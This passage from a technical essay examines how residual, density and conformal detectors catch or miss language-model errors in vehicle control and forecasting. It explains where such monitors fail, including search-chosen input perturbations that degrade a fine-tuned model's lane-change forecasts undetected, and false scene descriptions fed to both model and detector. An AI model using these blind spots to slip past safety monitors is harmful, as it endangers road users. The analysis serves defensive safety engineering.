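The matrix $F$ is the control law, which turns the estimated state into a command. For the car, the law might add 0.05 metres per second squared for every metre the gap exceeds its target and subtract 0.4 for every metre per second the gap is closing. At the correct distance and equal speeds it commands zero, so the language model's mistaken command of 1 metre per second squared differs from the law's by 1 in the first step. Four seconds later, the gap is 8 metres too short and closing at 4 metres per second. The law now commands braking at 2 metres per second squared, so the difference has grown to 3.

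This works because someone has written down $F$. A language model that issues commands has no such matrix. Its output depends on billions of parameters, on images and text that may not be part of the estimated state, and often on random sampling. A second copy with the same parameters and inputs would probably repeat the mistake. Random sampling could make the copies disagree, but it could do so even when both answers are acceptable.

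Engineers could use a conventional control law as the twin, but the residual would then measure every departure from that law, including justified ones. If the model slows the car because a ball has rolled into the road, a law that uses only gap and closing speed will give a different command. A threshold tight enough to catch the mistaken acceleration would also block responses like this one, which the developers installed the model to provide.

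A twin seems better suited to a language model used as the supervisor, because a conventional controller with a known law still computes the command. However, the reference, which is the target the controller tries to reach, also cancels out. Suppose the supervisor wrongly lowers the desired gap from 40 to 20 metres. The law responds with an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared. A twin that receives the new target computes the same value, so the difference is zero. In Xue and colleagues' derivation, the reference drops out of the controller's residual just as the command drops out of the plant's.

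Withholding the new target from the twin does not solve the problem, because the wrong target would then produce a difference of 1 metre per second squared, while a correct increase to 70 metres in heavy rain would produce 1.5. Xue and colleagues note that the plant side generally cannot access the reference in real time, and they restrict their method to references that are zero or follow a fixed pattern. This excludes a supervisor that adapts the target to the situation. Ding and colleagues instead send an encoded signal from the plant to the monitoring station, where the reference is available. Their method can detect tampering in transit, but it assumes the reference itself is correct.

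A twin can therefore show that the controller did not follow its law or its target. It cannot show that the target was wrong.

### A wrong forecast

Suppose the language model only predicts what other road users will do, and it wrongly predicts that the third car will keep its lane even though that car's indicator is flashing. The residual detector does not receive this forecast, so a developer first has to add a comparison between the forecast and the car's measured position. In that comparison, "keeps its lane" means a lateral displacement of zero, apart from noise.

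The third car moves over by one lane width, 3.5 metres, in five seconds. A smooth lane change, with no sideways speed at the beginning or the end, follows

$$y(t) = 3.5\left[\frac{t}{5} - \frac{\sin(2\pi t/5)}{2\pi}\right]$$

where $y$ is the displacement in metres and $t$ the time in seconds. Let the position measurement have a standard deviation of 0.15 metres, so that a three-sigma test raises an alarm at 0.45 metres.

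After half a second, the car has moved 2 centimetres, and after a full second, 17 centimetres. It reaches 0.45 metres, which triggers the alarm, after about 1.4 seconds, although noise can make the alarm slightly earlier or later. If the car is 1.8 metres wide and started in the middle of its lane, its side was 0.85 metres from the line and crosses it after about 1.8 seconds. The alarm therefore comes 0.4 seconds before the crossing, and the rear car travels 12 metres in that time.

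Halving the sensor noise and the threshold brings the alarm forward by only 0.3 seconds, because the displacement at first grows roughly with the cube of time. Reducing false alarms delays detection. A three-sigma test raises about a hundred false alarms an hour, and cutting that to one requires a threshold of about 4.2 sigma, or 0.63 metres, which the car reaches after 1.6 seconds. Physical checks that use sideways speed as well as position can respond sooner, but they also need the car to start moving sideways.

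The forecast was wrong before the lane change began. If the model issued it two seconds earlier, with the indicator already flashing, the first alarm comes 3.4 seconds after the mistake. Evidence against the forecast was in the camera image all that time, but the residual test does not use the image.

The residual does show this error, but only after a delay, so Yang and colleagues are right about the word "immediate". The delay comes from the other car's motion, and a conventional predictor that chose the wrong manoeuvre would have the same delay. The alarm also cannot distinguish a hallucination from a reasonable forecast that turned out wrong, because the measured displacement is the same in both cases.

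Some wrong forecasts may never show up in the residual. If the model ignores the other driver's indicator and predicts no lane change, the rear car keeps its distance short. The other driver, who wanted to move over, may see too little room and stay in the lane. The prediction then matches the outcome, and a log of forecast errors records a success, although the error itself prevented the lane change. The opposite mistake can also fulfil itself. If the model predicts a lane change that nobody intended, the rear car opens a gap, and the other driver may move into it.

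### Why a Gaussian error model does not fit

The threshold of 0.45 metres is based on the assumption that forecast errors are distributed like measurement noise, with many small errors and almost no large ones. The chi-square test relies on this normal, or Gaussian, distribution. Suppose a developer records the language model's actual errors. In 98 per cent of cases the forecast lane is right, leaving only the measurement noise of 0.15 metres. In the other 2 per cent the lane is wrong, and the forecast is off by 3.5 metres at the end of the manoeuvre.

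If the developer fits a single normal distribution to these data, the variance has two parts:

$$\sigma^2 = 0.15^2 + 0.02 \times 0.98 \times 3.5^2 \approx 0.26\ \text{m}^2$$

The standard deviation rises to about 0.51 metres, which raises the three-sigma threshold from 0.45 to about 1.5 metres. In the lane-change example, the alarm now comes after roughly 2.35 seconds, half a second after the car has crossed the line. By then its side is about 0.7 metres inside the rear car's lane.

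The fitted distribution describes neither kind of error well. It gives a 3.5-metre error a probability of less than one in ten billion, but one in fifty errors in the data is that large. For the ordinary cases, the new threshold of 1.5 metres is ten times the true standard deviation. Because the rare wrong choices raised the threshold, a camera that had slipped in its mount and shifted every position by a metre would now go unnoticed, although the original threshold would have caught it at once.

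An adaptive threshold can make this worse. Doostmohammadian and Rabiee mention adaptive thresholds as a possible extension of their method because they can reduce false alarms when the noise covariance changes over time. But if the detector estimates the covariance from the last 50 forecasts, a single forecast of the wrong lane raises the threshold to about 1.5 metres until that forecast leaves the window. The detector is therefore slowest to respond just after the language model has made a serious mistake.

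Removing wrong-lane predictions from the data before fitting restores the threshold of 0.45 metres, but the false-alarm rate then describes only the cases in which the model chose the right lane. To describe both kinds of error, a developer needs a model with two parts, one for the noise within a lane and one for the probability of choosing the wrong lane. That probability is hard to supply because it may be very different in fog or at an unfamiliar junction. Yang and colleagues point out that controllers need a structured description of uncertainty, such as a maximum size. Whether a detector can catch wrong-lane errors does not determine whether the controller can still treat them as bounded disturbances.

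### A wrong statement about the present

A language model can also make a false claim about the current state. A claim here is a checkable statement by a model about the state, the future or the effect of an action. If the model's output puts the car in front 60 metres away and the radar reads 45, the difference is 50 times the standard deviation of 0.3 metres. A detector that compares the two will find the error in one step.

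More generally, let the claimed state differ from the true one by $\delta$. Someone who starts from the claim and predicts the measurements $k$ steps ahead will be wrong by

$$C A^k \delta$$

apart from noise. If $C\delta$ is not zero, the error affects the current measurement. If it is zero but a later term is not, the error shows with a delay. Suppose the radar measured only the gap, and the model's claim about the closing speed were wrong by half a metre per second. At first the measurement would fit the claim. After 1.8 seconds, the predicted gap would be off by 0.9 metres, or three standard deviations. If all the terms are zero, the measurements do not constrain the claim, and no residual test can check it.

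No sensor in the example measures grip, so whether the false claim "The road is dry" affects the residual depends on how hard the car brakes. Suppose the tyres can deliver a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared on a dry road but only 5 on this wet one. When the car brakes gently at 2, it behaves identically on both surfaces, and the false claim has no effect on the residual. When it has to brake at 7, it falls short by 2, and the error in the closing speed grows by 0.2 metres per second at each step. The error soon shows up in the residual, but by then the car is already in an emergency and needs the missing grip.

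Yang and colleagues give the example of a slightly altered image that causes a language model to mistake stopping for driving, an error they consider hard to detect at the level of physical states. If the model makes this error about a braking car in front, radar readings can quickly reveal it. Braking at 3 metres per second squared changes the closing speed by 0.9 metres per second in 0.3 seconds, or six standard deviations. But the system may not connect the model's claim to the radar reading. Yang and colleagues' argument is stronger for claims such as "the driver has seen us", which no sensor in the car measures directly.

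A wrong statement can also affect the residual by changing the observer. *Design of a robust observer-based fault detection* (2019) studies plants that switch between several sets of equations. When the plant runs in mode $q$ and the observer assumes mode $\hat{q}$, the error equation gains the term $(A_q - A_{\hat{q}})\,x$. If a language model selected the observer's mode and claimed that an open switch in a power grid was closed, the observer would calculate with the wrong network, and its predicted voltages could differ from the measured ones. The size of the effect depends on the state $x$. If hardly any current would flow through the closed switch, the two networks behave almost identically and the mistake may not show in the residual.

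Bahi and Masrur's simulation allows a rough comparison of the three kinds of output. One of their baselines is a classical residual test that power engineers use to detect bad measurements. They gave it the forecaster's and estimator's claims as if these were additional measurements, so it had more information than an existing detector normally would. They scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a detector that ranks every false message above every correct one. Random guessing would score about 0.04 on their full test set.

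The residual test scored 0.874 on the estimator's voltage claims, 0.605 on the dispatcher's messages and 0.357 on the forecaster's. Voltages at neighbouring points depend on one another, and the simulated grid had voltage meters at 16 of 97 points, so a false voltage often contradicts a measurement. A wrong forecast for one load does not, because the error can be smaller than the noise in the substation's power meter. The grid's 96 loads reach a combined peak of 10.6 megawatts, or about 0.11 each, so a 20 per cent error in one average load is about 0.02 megawatts. The meter's 0.5 per cent noise is 0.05 megawatts at a flow of 10 megawatts.

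The forecaster also made errors that nobody had planted. Even the neural network that Bahi and Masrur trained to check claims against physics flagged only 27 per cent of these natural errors in load. They explain that a forecast error at one point leaves almost no trace in the measurements of the same step.

The dispatcher's score of 0.605 is consistent with the cancellation, because its messages include not only a command but also the highest voltage it expects and the total power it will curtail. Some of its errors also came from false forecasts or estimates it had received. The scores come from one simulated grid in which only the dispatcher was a language model, so they are better evidence of which quantities the physics constrains than of how language models fail.

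| Wrong output | What the detector compares | When the error shows | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command: accelerate at 1 m/s² without a reason | Measured motion with the motion predicted for the same command | Never through the residual if the model of the car is exact; otherwise according to the size of the command | Whether the command was right |
| Forecast: "the third car keeps its lane" | Measured position of the third car with the forecast position | About 1.4 s after the car starts to move over, with a threshold of 0.45 m | The error until the car moves, and any error that the rear car's own reaction prevents from showing |
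| Statement about the present: "the road is dry" | Measurements with the values that the statement implies | At once if a sensor measures the quantity; later if it affects other measurements | Anything that the measurements do not constrain |

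## Why a plausible error can look statistically normal

A distribution detector needs no equations for the plant, so a developer can apply it to a language model's forecasts and commands. It can catch errors that look different from the record of normal operation, but a false forecast that a vehicle "keeps its lane" looks exactly like the most common entry in that record.

### How the detectors score a case

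Density models estimate the probability $p$ of each case and usually score it by $-\ln p$, so improbable cases get high scores. The developer sets a threshold that, for example, 95 per cent of normal cases stay below. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. After training on normal data, it reconstructs familiar patterns well, so a large reconstruction error counts as an anomaly. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random values of randomly chosen signals until each case is separated from the rest, which takes fewer splits for an unusual case. Other detectors use distance in feature space. They pass the data through a neural network, take the numbers from one layer, and measure how far these are from the numbers for normal cases.

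All four designs assume that normal operation has a stable distribution and that errors fall outside it. The second assumption fits many sensor faults, but it fits a language model's errors less well. Training teaches the model to produce likely outputs, so its mistakes tend to be likely outputs too.

### When the common answer is wrong

Suppose that 90 per cent of neighbouring cars keep their lane over the next few seconds and 10 per cent change it. A density model that knows only these frequencies assigns the scores

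$$-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.11 \quad \text{("keeps its lane")}, \qquad -\ln 0.1 \approx 2.3 \quad \text{("changes lane")}$$

The detector gives the incorrect prediction "keeps its lane" an anomaly score of 0.11 and the correct prediction "changes lane" a score of 2.3. A lower score means a more normal prediction, so the detector rates the error as more normal than the correct answer.

In 1,000 such situations, 100 cars change lane. If the language model misses 20 of these changes and predicts nine that never happen, it makes 89 "changes lane" forecasts, of which 80 are correct. A detector with a threshold between the two scores raises an alarm for all 89. These include the nine false forecasts, which would only have made the rear car leave more room, but none of the 20 forecasts that miss a lane change and leave the rear car too close. A threshold above both scores produces no alarms, and one below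 0.11 produces an alarm for every forecast.

Real motorway traffic can be even more lopsided. *Robustness of LLM-enabled vehicle trajectory prediction under data security threats* (Wang and Liu, 2025) uses highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. It contains about 5,600 complete lane changes among more than 110,000 vehicles. At one change for every 20 vehicles, the scores would be 0.05 and 3.0.

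The other designs have the same weakness. An autoencoder is trained most on reconstructing the common manoeuvre, an isolation forest needs many splits to separate that manoeuvre from its neighbours, and the manoeuvre lies in the middle of the densest cluster in feature space.

A detector can instead judge many outputs together. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) describes the typicality test, which compares a batch's average score with the average expected in normal operation, here 0.33. A model stuck on "keeps its lane" would average 0.11. If the situations are independent, 50 such answers in a row would occur in normal operation only 0.5 per cent of the time, so the test can detect a stuck model. The model in the example, however, predicts 89 lane changes in 1,000 situations instead of 100, and chance alone often produces a difference of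 that size. The test also can't identify which forecast was wrong.

### Adding the scene to the calculation

The detector does better if it knows something about the scene. Suppose the indicator flashes in 60 per cent of the situations before a lane change, and in 1 per cent of those in which the car keeps its lane. When the indicator is flashing, the probability of a lane change is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.6}{0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.01} \approx 0.87$$

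| What the detector knows | Score of "keeps its lane" | Score of "changes lane" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the scene | 0.11 | 2.3 |
| The indicator is flashing | 2.0 | 0.14 |
| The indicator is off, a misreading | 0.04 | 3.1 |

When the detector has the correct information, the false prediction "keeps its lane" gets the higher score. In the last row, the detector takes the state of the indicator from the same language model that overlooked the flashing, and the error looks even more normal than it did without any scene information. An attacker can achieve the same effect by feeding the model a coherent but false description, if the detector also relies on that description.

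The detector therefore needs its own way to interpret the scene, such as a separate network that recognises indicators. This makes it, in effect, a second predictor of lane changes. It can be less accurate than the language model and still be useful, as long as it makes different mistakes. However, two networks trained on similar images may both miss an indicator in low sun. Estimating the probabilities also requires data, and recordings may contain thousands of flashing indicators but very few on a wet slip road at night beside a broken-down lorry.

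### The limit of a perfect density model

A developer might hope to solve the problem with more data and a better estimate of the distribution. Le Lan and Dinh prove that even the exact density cannot guarantee correct detection, because the ranking of cases depends on the form in which someone expresses the data. If an invertible function $f$ converts a measurement $x$ into another form, the density becomes

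$$p_{f(X)}\bigl(f(x)\bigr) = p_X(x)\,\left|\frac{df}{dx}\right|^{-1}$$

The density falls where $f$ spreads values out and rises where it squeezes them together. For example, recordings that include traffic jams might have a density of 0.002 per metre at a gap of 4 metres and 0.001 per metre at a gap of 100 metres. A detector that works in metres rates the 100-metre gap as more abnormal. If the detector uses the natural logarithm of the gap instead, the formula multiplies each density by the gap. The densities become 0.008 and 0.1, so the 4-metre gap is now rated as more abnormal, even though both sets of densities are exact and describe the same traffic.

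The theorem covers much more than changes of units. For almost any scoring of the cases, some invertible re-expression of the data makes the density equal to that score. When each case has two or more measurements, a re-expression can swap the densities of a normal and an abnormal case while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that developers rarely distort their data on purpose. But a camera's tuning and image processing also re-express the scene, and few developers know how this affects the ranking of cases by density.

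The proof covers continuous quantities. Probabilities of separate categories, such as the 90 and 10 per cent, stay the same under any re-expression, but they depend on how the developer defines the categories. If the developer splits "keeps its lane" by speed into ten equally common variants, each has a probability of 9 per cent and a score of 2.4, so "changes lane", still at 2.3, now has the lowest score and counts as the most normal output.

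Le Lan and Dinh recommend building prior knowledge into the detector, for instance by dividing the density of normal cases by the density of anomalies. This ratio doesn't depend on how the data are represented, but someone has to supply the distribution of anomalies. In the 1,000 situations above, "keeps its lane" makes up 92 per cent of the correct forecasts and 69 per cent of the wrong ones. The ratio is only 1.3, so the label alone is weak evidence that a forecast is right, even when the developer knows both distributions.

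### Ordinary inputs that lead to wrong forecasts

Wang and Liu tested how far a small error in the input can move a forecast. They fine-tuned Llama-2-13B, an open language model from 2023, on the highD recordings. The model receives a text listing a car's speed and recent positions, along with its neighbours' speeds and distances, and predicts the car's manoeuvre and its path over four seconds. Wang and Liu then changed one value of one neighbouring vehicle by at most 10 per cent, within physical limits, and searched for the change that worsened the forecast most. For comparison, they made random changes of the same size.

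| Input, 1,000 test cases | Position error after 4 s | F1 score for the manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.70 m | 92 |
| One value changed at random | 0.66 m | 91 |
| One value changed by the search | 0.90 m | 81 |

The F1 score combines the share of predicted manoeuvres that are right with the share of actual manoeuvres that the model predicts, and its maximum here is 100. The share of "keeps its lane" forecasts that were correct fell from 81 to 64 per cent. The published scores imply that the test set had roughly equal numbers of lane-keeping cases, left changes and right changes. A larger share of these forecasts would be right on a real motorway, where lane-keeping is more common.

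A distribution detector is unlikely to detect the altered input. In a sample prompt from the study, a neighbouring car travels at 85 km/h. Changing that by 10 per cent gives 77 or 94 km/h, both ordinary motorway speeds. A residual detector could do better if the car's own radar measures that neighbour, because the error of 2.4 m/s is about 16 times the radar noise of 0.15 m/s assumed earlier. If the speed arrives by radio from another vehicle and no sensor measures it, a residual detector doesn't help either.

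Random changes had no clear effect, so a developer who tests such a model only with random noise could wrongly conclude that it is robust. Changes of up to 30 per cent, again chosen by the search, lowered the F1 score to 72. A version that writes down its reasons before it answers was less affected, and its score fell from 95 to 88. Wang and Liu tested neither an anomaly detector nor a conventional predictor, so their results do not show that language models are more fragile than the alternatives.

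### Plausible answers without an image

A model can also give a normal-looking answer because it ignores its input. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) describes DriveBench, a test in which 12 vision-language models answered driving questions, first with camera images and then with completely black ones. On multiple-choice questions about how other road users were moving, GPT-4o answered 59.0 per cent correctly with the camera images and 59.5 per cent with the black ones. Guessing would give about 33 per cent.

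The questions themselves helped, because they named the camera and the object's position in the picture, from which a model can guess the direction of travel. The dataset behind the test was also unbalanced. "Going straight" was the right answer to 78.6 per cent of the questions about the car's own behaviour until Xie and colleagues resampled it. One version of LLaVA-1.5 scored 50 per cent with and without images, and kept answering "going ahead" whatever damage the images had. The larger Qwen2-VL model, however, dropped from 60.0 to 23.5 per cent, so it had clearly been using the images.

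If the camera sends a black frame and the model still answers "going ahead", a detector that checks only the answers would find nothing unusual, because that is usually the most common answer. A detector that checks the images would flag the frame immediately, but neither would detect an error when the image is fine and the model doesn't use it. Detectors that read the model's internal activations may have a better chance of detecting that error.

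The models in DriveBench date from 2024 or earlier. A newer test, *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026), added fog, rain or snow to clear images and repeated the same yes-or-no questions. Six small open models changed their answers in 29 per cent of the pairs on average, with a range from 13 to 39 per cent. This figure is hard to judge alone, because bad weather should change the answers to some questions but not others. The results are clearer for the smallest model, Moondream, which was right on 80 per cent of the questions about night scenes but only 37 per cent of those about clear days. It tended to answer yes, which is usually right at night when the question is whether to turn on the headlights.

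Models can be trained to abstain when they lack evidence. In *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das (2026) ask each question twice, once with the necessary camera views and once without them, when the right response is to abstain. The best model without special training answered 67 per cent of questions correctly when it had the evidence, but only 22 per cent of the question pairs met the full standard, which requires a correct answer, an abstention and the correct location of all the relevant evidence. After training, Gemma-4-12B met this standard on 63 per cent of pairs. Such abstentions would be useful to a detector because, unlike confident guesses, they look different from ordinary answers.

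There has been little research on the problem in driving so far. Wu and colleagues searched a database for titles combining "autonomous driving" with "hallucination" and found two papers.

### What conformal calibration guarantees

Conformal calibration sets a detector's threshold without assuming a normal distribution or any other particular shape. The developer collects $n$ normal cases that played no part in training and records their anomaly scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$. A new case with the score $s_{\text{new}}$ gets the p-value

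$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s_{\text{new}}\}}{n+1}$$

where $\#$ counts the calibration cases that score at least as high. The detector raises an alarm if $p$ is no larger than the tolerated false-alarm rate $\varepsilon$. With 999 calibration cases and $\varepsilon$ = 1 per cent, it does so when at most nine of them score as high as the new case.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the order of the calibration and new cases carries no information. If the new case is normal and exchangeable with the others, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000. The chance that it ranks among the top ten is therefore at most 1 per cent. This holds for any distribution, even if the score is bad at detecting anomalies.

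A poor score still makes a poor detector. Suppose 100 of the 999 calibration cases are lane changes, scored as in the 90/10 example. A forecast of "changes lane" has a p-value of 101/1,000, or about 0.10, and a forecast of "keeps its lane" has a p-value of 1. At $\varepsilon$ = 5 per cent, the detector never raises an alarm. At 15 per cent, it raises one for every predicted lane change. The guarantee holds at both levels, but the detector misses every false "keeps its lane" forecast.

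The guarantee also applies only to the average false-alarm rate across all conditions. If the rate is 0.5 per cent in clear weather and 10.5 per cent in fog, and fog accounts for 5 per cent of the driving, the overall rate is still the guaranteed 1 per cent. A low rate also requires many calibration cases, at least 35,999 for one false alarm an hour at ten tests a second. An hour of driving supplies that many frames, but successive frames are nearly identical and all come from the same road and weather, so they are not exchangeable with frames from another day.

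In a control loop, the detector can destroy exchangeability. When an alarm makes the car slow down, the gap ahead grows and other drivers move into it. The next cases then come from traffic that was rare during calibration, when no detector intervened. If these cases score higher, they cause more alarms and more braking. Changes in the car's driving policy have a similar effect. Researchers have measured failures of exchangeability in tests with planted errors.

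Updating the language model can invalidate the detector's calibration. Suppose the old version's scores exceeded the threshold in 1 per cent of normal cases and the new version's exceed it in 5 per cent, only because it reports confidence differently. The operator would then get five times as many false alarms. If the new version is more confident even when it is wrong, the detector raises fewer alarms and misses more errors. The developer therefore has to collect new calibration scores for every version, which is difficult if the supplier updates the model without notice.

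### SafePath and its assumptions

*SafePath* (Doula, Mühlhäuser and Sanchez Guinea, 2025) applies conformal calibration to path planning. One language model proposes several paths, and a second chooses among them as lettered options in a multiple-choice question. Each path's score is 1 minus the probability the second model gives to its letter. For a target probability of 90 per cent and 5,000 calibration cases, the cut-off is the 4,501st-smallest calibration score, and the system keeps every path that scores no higher. If one path remains, the car takes it. If several similar paths remain, the car takes the one with the fewest predicted collisions. If the paths differ clearly or none remains, a human takes over. According to the paper's theorem, the final path is safe with at least the target probability.

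Besides exchangeability, the proof assumes that the calibration data contain only safe driving, that similar paths are equally safe, and that a human who takes over always acts safely. SafePath measures similarity between text descriptions of the paths, so two paths a metre apart may differ by only one digit. The first language model must also propose at least one safe path, or the selection will contain none. When Doula and colleagues measured how often the selection contained the right path, they added the recorded path to the candidates, which is impossible on the road because the car has not driven the path yet.

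Even with this help, the selection contained the right path in 87 per cent of cases when the target was 90 per cent, and in 37 per cent when the target was 50 per cent. These shortfalls suggest that the calibration and test cases were not exchangeable.

SafePath reduced collisions on recorded scenes to 0.13 per cent, from 0.44 per cent for an earlier planner, GPT-Driver. However, the appendix reports this result for a target of only 50 per cent and gives 0.20 per cent for a target of 70 per cent. Choosing at random among the remaining paths gave a collision rate of 0.37 per cent at the 50 per cent target. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from the ordinary check for predicted collisions, which works without the conformal guarantee.

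### Alarms on novel but harmless scenes

A detector can also make the opposite error and flag something rare but harmless. In a motorway traffic jam in Germany, drivers move to the edges of their lanes to let an ambulance through. Few recordings contain this, so a correct forecast that the car ahead will pull over looks anomalous. In Waymo's example of the burning vehicle, the correct advice to turn around would look anomalous too. Developers add language models partly to handle such scenes, and these are where a distribution detector is most likely to flag the model's output. A false alarm can also be dangerous if the car responds by braking hard in fast traffic.

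When errors are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose a language model makes ten serious errors in 10,000 forecasts, and a detector catches 80 per cent of errors and has a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The detector would raise eight justified alarms and about 100 false ones. On a test set in which half the cases are errors, 99 per cent of its alarms would be justified. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020) criticises public test sets for containing too many anomalies. In some of their recordings, more than half of the test data is a single stretch marked as anomalous, whereas in most real settings the probability of an anomaly is barely above zero.

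Some of the false alarms arise because the score mixes two questions, whether the scene is rare and whether the output fits the scene. For a density model, the two parts simply add up:

$$-\ln p(\text{scene}, \text{output}) = -\ln p(\text{scene}) - \ln p(\text{output} \mid \text{scene})$$

If the ambulance scene has a probability of 1 in 100,000 and the correct forecast has a probability of 90 per cent in that scene, the total is 11.5 + 0.1 = 11.6. The flashing indicator from the earlier example has a probability of 6.9 per cent, so the total for the false forecast "keeps its lane" is 2.7 + 2.0 = 4.7. The detector therefore rates the harmless but unusual ambulance scene as far more abnormal than the hallucination.

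Using only the second part would put the two in the correct order, scoring the ambulance 0.1 and the hallucination 2.0. But a developer needs many recordings of ambulance scenes to estimate that 90 per cent of drivers pull over, and the scene is novel to the detector because those recordings are missing.

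## Turning a prediction in words into quantities that can be checked

Even in a rare scene, if a language model predicts that another car will change lane, that car should gain lateral speed and move closer to the lane marking, and sensors can measure both. In a commentary, Yang and colleagues propose that software convert a forecast of "lane-change intent" into a lateral displacement rate and a time to the lane boundary, then compare these with the prediction of a physical model. They leave open how to choose the deadline, the tolerance and the waiting time, which determine how early an alarm comes and how often it is false.

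### From a label to an expected motion

The label "will change lane" fits almost any motion, because the car could still change lane a minute later. Suppose the developer therefore defines it as "the side of the car crosses the marking within four seconds". In the lane change from the earlier example, the car moves over by 3.5 metres in five seconds, and its side starts 0.85 metres from the marking. Its lateral speed in metres per second is the derivative of the displacement $y$:

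$$v(t) = 0.7\left[1 - \cos\frac{2\pi t}{5}\right]$$

The speed peaks at 1.4 metres per second after 2.5 seconds. The time to the lane boundary is the remaining distance divided by the speed, $(0.85 - y)/v$.

The car's side reaches the marking 1.8 seconds after the manoeuvre begins, so the manoeuvre has to begin within 2.2 seconds of the forecast to meet the four-second deadline. The car's lateral speed passes 0.3 metres per second about 0.8 seconds into the manoeuvre. If the lateral speed is still below that three seconds after the forecast, the forecast is probably wrong, unless the driver changes lane very abruptly. Sensors can disprove the forecast "keeps its lane" sooner, because it implies a lateral speed near zero at every moment.

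The shape of the curve matters little. *The highD Dataset* (2018) models lane changes with a fifth-degree polynomial, and for the same width and duration that curve reaches 0.3 metres per second after 0.7 seconds instead of 0.8. The duration matters more, since an eight-second lane change takes 1.6 seconds to reach that speed.

Labels such as "will brake" or "will turn left" can be converted to measurable quantities in the same way. "Will yield" is harder to convert, because a car that slows down may be yielding or just approaching a bend. "The driver is impatient" has no agreed physical meaning, so a developer has to leave it unchecked or replace it with a narrower claim.

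The translation can work well when a claim names measured quantities, as *INVARLLM* (Abshari, Shi and colleagues, 2024) shows for a water plant. A language model reads the plant's documentation and proposes relations between sensors, for example that the level in a tank changes in proportion to inflow minus outflow. Software then tests each relation against logs of normal operation and discards those that the data contradict, including hallucinated ones. The remaining relations detected 29 attacks in one public dataset and 13 in another, with no false alarms. These relations hold permanently, so there is time to test them before use, whereas a forecast about the third car concerns a single event in the next few seconds.

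### Lateral speed and ordinary drift

If the rear car's sensors measure the third car's lateral speed with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres per second, a three-sigma test of the forecast "keeps its lane" raises an alarm at 0.3 metres per second. The example car reaches that speed after about 0.8 seconds, when it has moved 8 centimetres. The position test took 1.4 seconds, so the speed test gives the rear car about 20 metres more warning. The alarm comes a second before the car's side crosses the marking.

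At that moment, the simple formula for the time to the lane boundary gives 2.6 seconds, far more than the true 1.05, because the car is still accelerating sideways. Including the lateral acceleration would correct most of this error, but acceleration is harder to measure than speed.

The threshold of 0.3 allows for measurement noise but not for drivers who wander within their lane. *Self-Perception Versus Objective Driving Behavior* (2024) measured this drift for 62 drivers on German roads, excluding lane changes. In rural bends, the lateral speed had a standard deviation of 0.75 per cent of the forward speed and peaked at about 1.6 per cent in a typical bend. At a forward speed of 30 metres per second, that would be 0.23 and 0.48 metres per second, so ordinary driving would regularly trigger the alarm. These figures probably overstate drift on a motorway, because drivers cut rural bends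 and the percentages may not hold at higher speeds. But even if the peak were a third lower, it would still exceed the threshold.

To tolerate this much drift, the developer can combine its standard deviation with that of the sensor noise, which gives about 0.25 metres per second and a three-sigma threshold of 0.74 metres per second. The example car reaches this threshold after 1.3 seconds. The position test also has to allow for drift. On straight sections, the same drivers' position varied around the lane centre with an average standard deviation of 0.24 metres. Combined with the sensor noise, this raises the position threshold to 0.85 metres, which is the distance to the marking. The position alarm then sounds only when the car's side crosses the line, still half a second later than the speed alarm.

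### How far ahead to predict

A physical predictor can combine the two tests by extrapolating the current motion. The simplest version assumes a constant lateral speed and predicts a displacement of $y + vh$ after a horizon of $h$ seconds. The forecast "keeps its lane" implies a displacement near zero, and the tolerance follows from the spread of both measurements:

$$3\sqrt{\sigma_y^2 + h^2\sigma_v^2}$$

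Here $\sigma_y$ and $\sigma_v$ are the standard deviations of position and lateral speed. The table shows how long after the start of the lane change the predictor contradicts the forecast in the example.

| Horizon | Tolerance, noise only | Alarm | Tolerance, noise and drift | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s (position only) | 0.45 m | 1.4 s | 0.85 m | 1.8 s |
| 1 s | 0.54 m | 0.9 s | 1.13 m | 1.3 s |
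| 2 s | 0.75 m | 0.8 s | 1.71 m | 1.2 s |
| 4 s | 1.28 m | 0.8 s | 3.08 m | 1.2 s |

A horizon longer than two seconds has almost no benefit, because it multiplies the uncertainty in the speed by as much as the speed itself.

A test of lateral speed alone can miss slow lane changes, so it needs to be combined with a position test. With the smooth curve used here, the lateral speed in a 3.5-metre lane change that takes $T$ seconds peaks at $7/T$ metres per second, so a lane change that takes more than about 9.5 seconds never reaches the threshold of 0.74 metres per second. *Real-World Scenario Mining for the Assessment of Automated Vehicles* (2020) also warns that the lateral speed can stay below the threshold during a whole lane change, and adds a minimum lateral movement.

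### Who sets the tolerance

Researchers don't agree on when a lane change begins. *Why Studying Cut-ins?* (2024) defines the start by a lateral speed of 0.15 metres per second with an observation time of one second, *Prediction of Highway Lane Changes Based on Prototype Trajectories* (2019) uses 0.2 metres per second, and *Driving Style Recognition Like an Expert Using Semantic Privileged Information* (2025) uses 0.34. The example car reaches these speeds after 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 seconds. *On the quantification of the spatiotemporal impact* (2024) defines the start as the moment when the lateral position stops oscillating and moves in one direction.

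These definitions are for labeling recordings, so the software can use data from later in the recording. A detector in a moving car has no later data to use, so if it has to observe a speed above 0.15 for a full second, the alarm comes after 1.5 seconds, slightly later than with the original position test.

The right tolerance also depends on who or what is driving the other car. *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (2025) found that lane-keeping systems stayed within 0.2 metres of the lane centre in good conditions. According to *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes* (2025), most of the tested assistance systems changed lanes at lower lateral speeds than human drivers. A threshold set for human drift would therefore be too loose for these cars and might delay detection of their lane changes. The rear car usually cannot tell which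 system the other car uses.

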